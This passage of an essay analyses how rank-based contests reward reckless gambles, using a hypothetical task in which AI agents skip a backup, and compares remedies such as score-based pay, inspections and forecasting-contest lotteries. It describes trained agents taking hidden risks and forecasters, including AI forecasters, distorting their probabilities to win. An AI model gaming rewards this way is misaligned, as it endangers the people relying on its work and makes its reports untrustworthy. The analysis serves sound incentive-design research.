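| One prize, two agents | 50% chance | 99% chance |
| Same, but an accident means disqualification | 50% | 99% |
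| Same, but skipping the backup means disqualification, and inspectors catch half of cases | 50% | 49.5% |
| Nine prizes, ten agents | 90% | 99% |
| Prize for the middle score of three | 33% | 0% |
| Bonus for any score of 10 or more | 100% | 99% |
| Payment by score, never below zero | 10 points | 10.89 points |
| Payment by score, losses included | 10 points | −9,989 points |

Adding prizes doesn't help here, because a gamble that nearly always gains a little is also a good way to avoid coming last.

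Rewarding competitors by score instead of rank removes the first premise. It works only if somebody measures the harm, includes it in the score and makes the agent bear it. People and firms can go bankrupt before they have paid for a disaster. A trained agent can't go bankrupt, since its reward is just a number. But developers sometimes cap rewards to keep training stable, and a cap on losses again limits the penalty for a disaster. Using scores also brings back the noise that led ArenaRL's developers to use rankings.

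Subtracting the harm from an agent's score is useless if rank still decides the reward. The risky plan already loses a million points when it fails, but the agent comes last whether or not those points are deducted. Disqualification after an accident has the same weakness. To deter an agent that is neither ahead nor behind, the penalty for an accident would have to be 49 times the value of the prize, on top of losing. If the agent was otherwise certain to lose, the penalty would have to be 99 times the value of the prize.

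Much smaller penalties are enough if they punish the risk instead of the accident. If inspectors catch half of the agents that skip the backup, disqualification alone is just enough to deter an agent that is level with its rival. An agent that is sure to lose unless it skips the backup needs a further penalty, but a fine equal to the prize would be enough. The drawback is that this requires inspections, and inspectors can only look for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

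Hvide proposes giving the highest prize to the "most moderate" output, and shows that this can sustain low risk and high effort. He also uses the result to explain workplace norms that promote mediocrity, which suggests a drawback. An agent that found a safe way to score 12 would not be rewarded for it. The rule also doesn't guarantee caution. If the other two agents both skip the backup, the middle score is usually 11, so an agent that plays safe will usually miss the top prize.

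*Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) studies an investor who hires a manager but can't control how much risk the manager takes. Under general conditions, the best contract pays a fixed bonus if the return is above a threshold. In the records example, a threshold of 10 makes the safe plan the better choice because extra points earn nothing, but a threshold of 10.5 makes the agent skip the backup. Whoever sets the bonus therefore has to know what safe work can achieve, and can't reward the agent for doing better.

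Hiding the standings stops trailing agents from taking long shots and leaders from reacting to them, but two agents that assume they are tied will still both skip the backup. It also prevents agents from learning from one another's results during the contest.

### Forecasting contests

Researchers have worked out these trade-offs most fully for forecasting contests, where the reckless act is an exaggerated probability. Organisers usually score forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster her best average score when she reports what she believes. A common one is

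score = 1 − (report − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first scores higher only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The last column below shows her chance of winning under the paper's proposed alternative, a lottery.

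| Her report | Average score | Chance if the highest score wins | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.840 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 0.818 | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 0.800 | 80% | 48.5% |

The data-science platform Kaggle ran a contest in 2017 to predict American college basketball games. The winner said that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

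Contestants who can see the standings distort their forecasts further. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, expects those in second or third place to exaggerate their probabilities as the last games approach. When he was leading his mathematics department's football forecasting contest with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the colleague in second place had been submitting all along. This protected his lead, since nearly identical forecasts would earn the two of them nearly identical scores on the remaining games.

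MacKay's remedy is to collect every forecast in advance. That stops people from reacting to the standings, but the forecaster with the 80% belief still has a reason to exaggerate from the start.

Asking more questions doesn't reliably fix the problem either. A forum post co-written by Sempere says that the distortion is greater when there are fewer questions, but it need not disappear in a long contest, as many people expect it to. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves this with the example of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and faces rivals who know nothing.

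Suppose the best forecaster in a contest faces eleven events, each with a true probability of 90%, and her rivals always say 50%. If she honestly says 90%, she loses to them 1.9% of the time. If she says 70%, her average score falls from 0.91 to 0.87 per event, but she loses only 0.3% of the time. She therefore gives deliberately worse forecasts to protect her lead. Monroe and colleagues also find a more encouraging case, in which two rivals stay roughly honest because each has a real chance of winning and is unsure what the other will report.

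Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always give every forecaster a strict reason to be honest. Their solution is to pick the winner partly by chance. With *n* forecasters and one event, each wins with probability

1/*n* + (her score − the average score of the others)/*n*.

With the lottery, a forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with her own score, and she can't affect the others' scores. Honest forecasts maximise her average score, so they also maximise her chance of winning. The lottery makes her reward depend on her absolute score instead of her rank, while still awarding a single prize. When there are many events, the organisers run a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most, which keeps forecasters honest as long as they see the events as unrelated.

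The drawback is that luck decides much of the result. Even a perfect forecaster among 100 hopeless ones has only about a 2% chance of winning any one lottery. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for how many events are enough to pick a nearly optimal forecaster. With 100 forecasters, an accuracy within 0.1 of the best and 95% confidence, the lotteries need about 444,000 events by these formulas. Picking the highest score would take about 1,500 if everyone were honest. The paper also offers a compromise that adds less randomness but keeps reports only approximately honest. The number of events it needs grows far more slowly as forecasters join.

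Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, partly because organisers dislike random winners. They propose instead to score each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted by how well those predictions matched events. This removes some of the luck without a lottery, but they have not fully worked out whether it rewards honesty.

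The forecasting site Metaculus uses a simpler compromise. According to its *Scores FAQ*, each forecaster gets a share of the prize money proportional to the square of her total score, and nothing if the total is negative. Squaring rewards some variance. A forecaster who expects a total of 10 doubles her average squared score by taking an even chance of 0 or 20, but if she expects 100, the same ten-point gamble adds only 1%. This helps explain why Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only when a tournament has enough independent questions. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain describes the aim as balancing rewards for top forecasters with encouragement to take part. A single large prize attracts more attention, as Netflix found when it offered $1 million for better film recommendations.

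*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that picking the top-scoring AI forecaster can also favour correlated gambles. Before the 2024 American election, an honest system would have averaged its forecasts for 2025 over both possible winners. A system that assumed one winner throughout would have been overconfident on every question the election affected, but would have had a good chance of coming first. It is unclear whether current models do this. Developers can avoid the incentive in training by using the score itself as the reward, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) did with five proper scoring rules. All five reward honesty in theory, but the forecasters trained with them differed noticeably.

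The lottery could in principle also discourage the two agents moving the records from skipping the backup. It requires scores with a lowest and a highest possible value, so the organiser would have to rescale scores from between −1,000,000 and 11 to between 0 and 1. Against a rival that plays safe, skipping the backup would then cut an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%. But a scale that includes the worst possible loss leaves almost no reward for doing the job slightly better. An agent that found a safe way to score 11 instead of 10 would raise its chance of winning by only 0.00005 percentage points.
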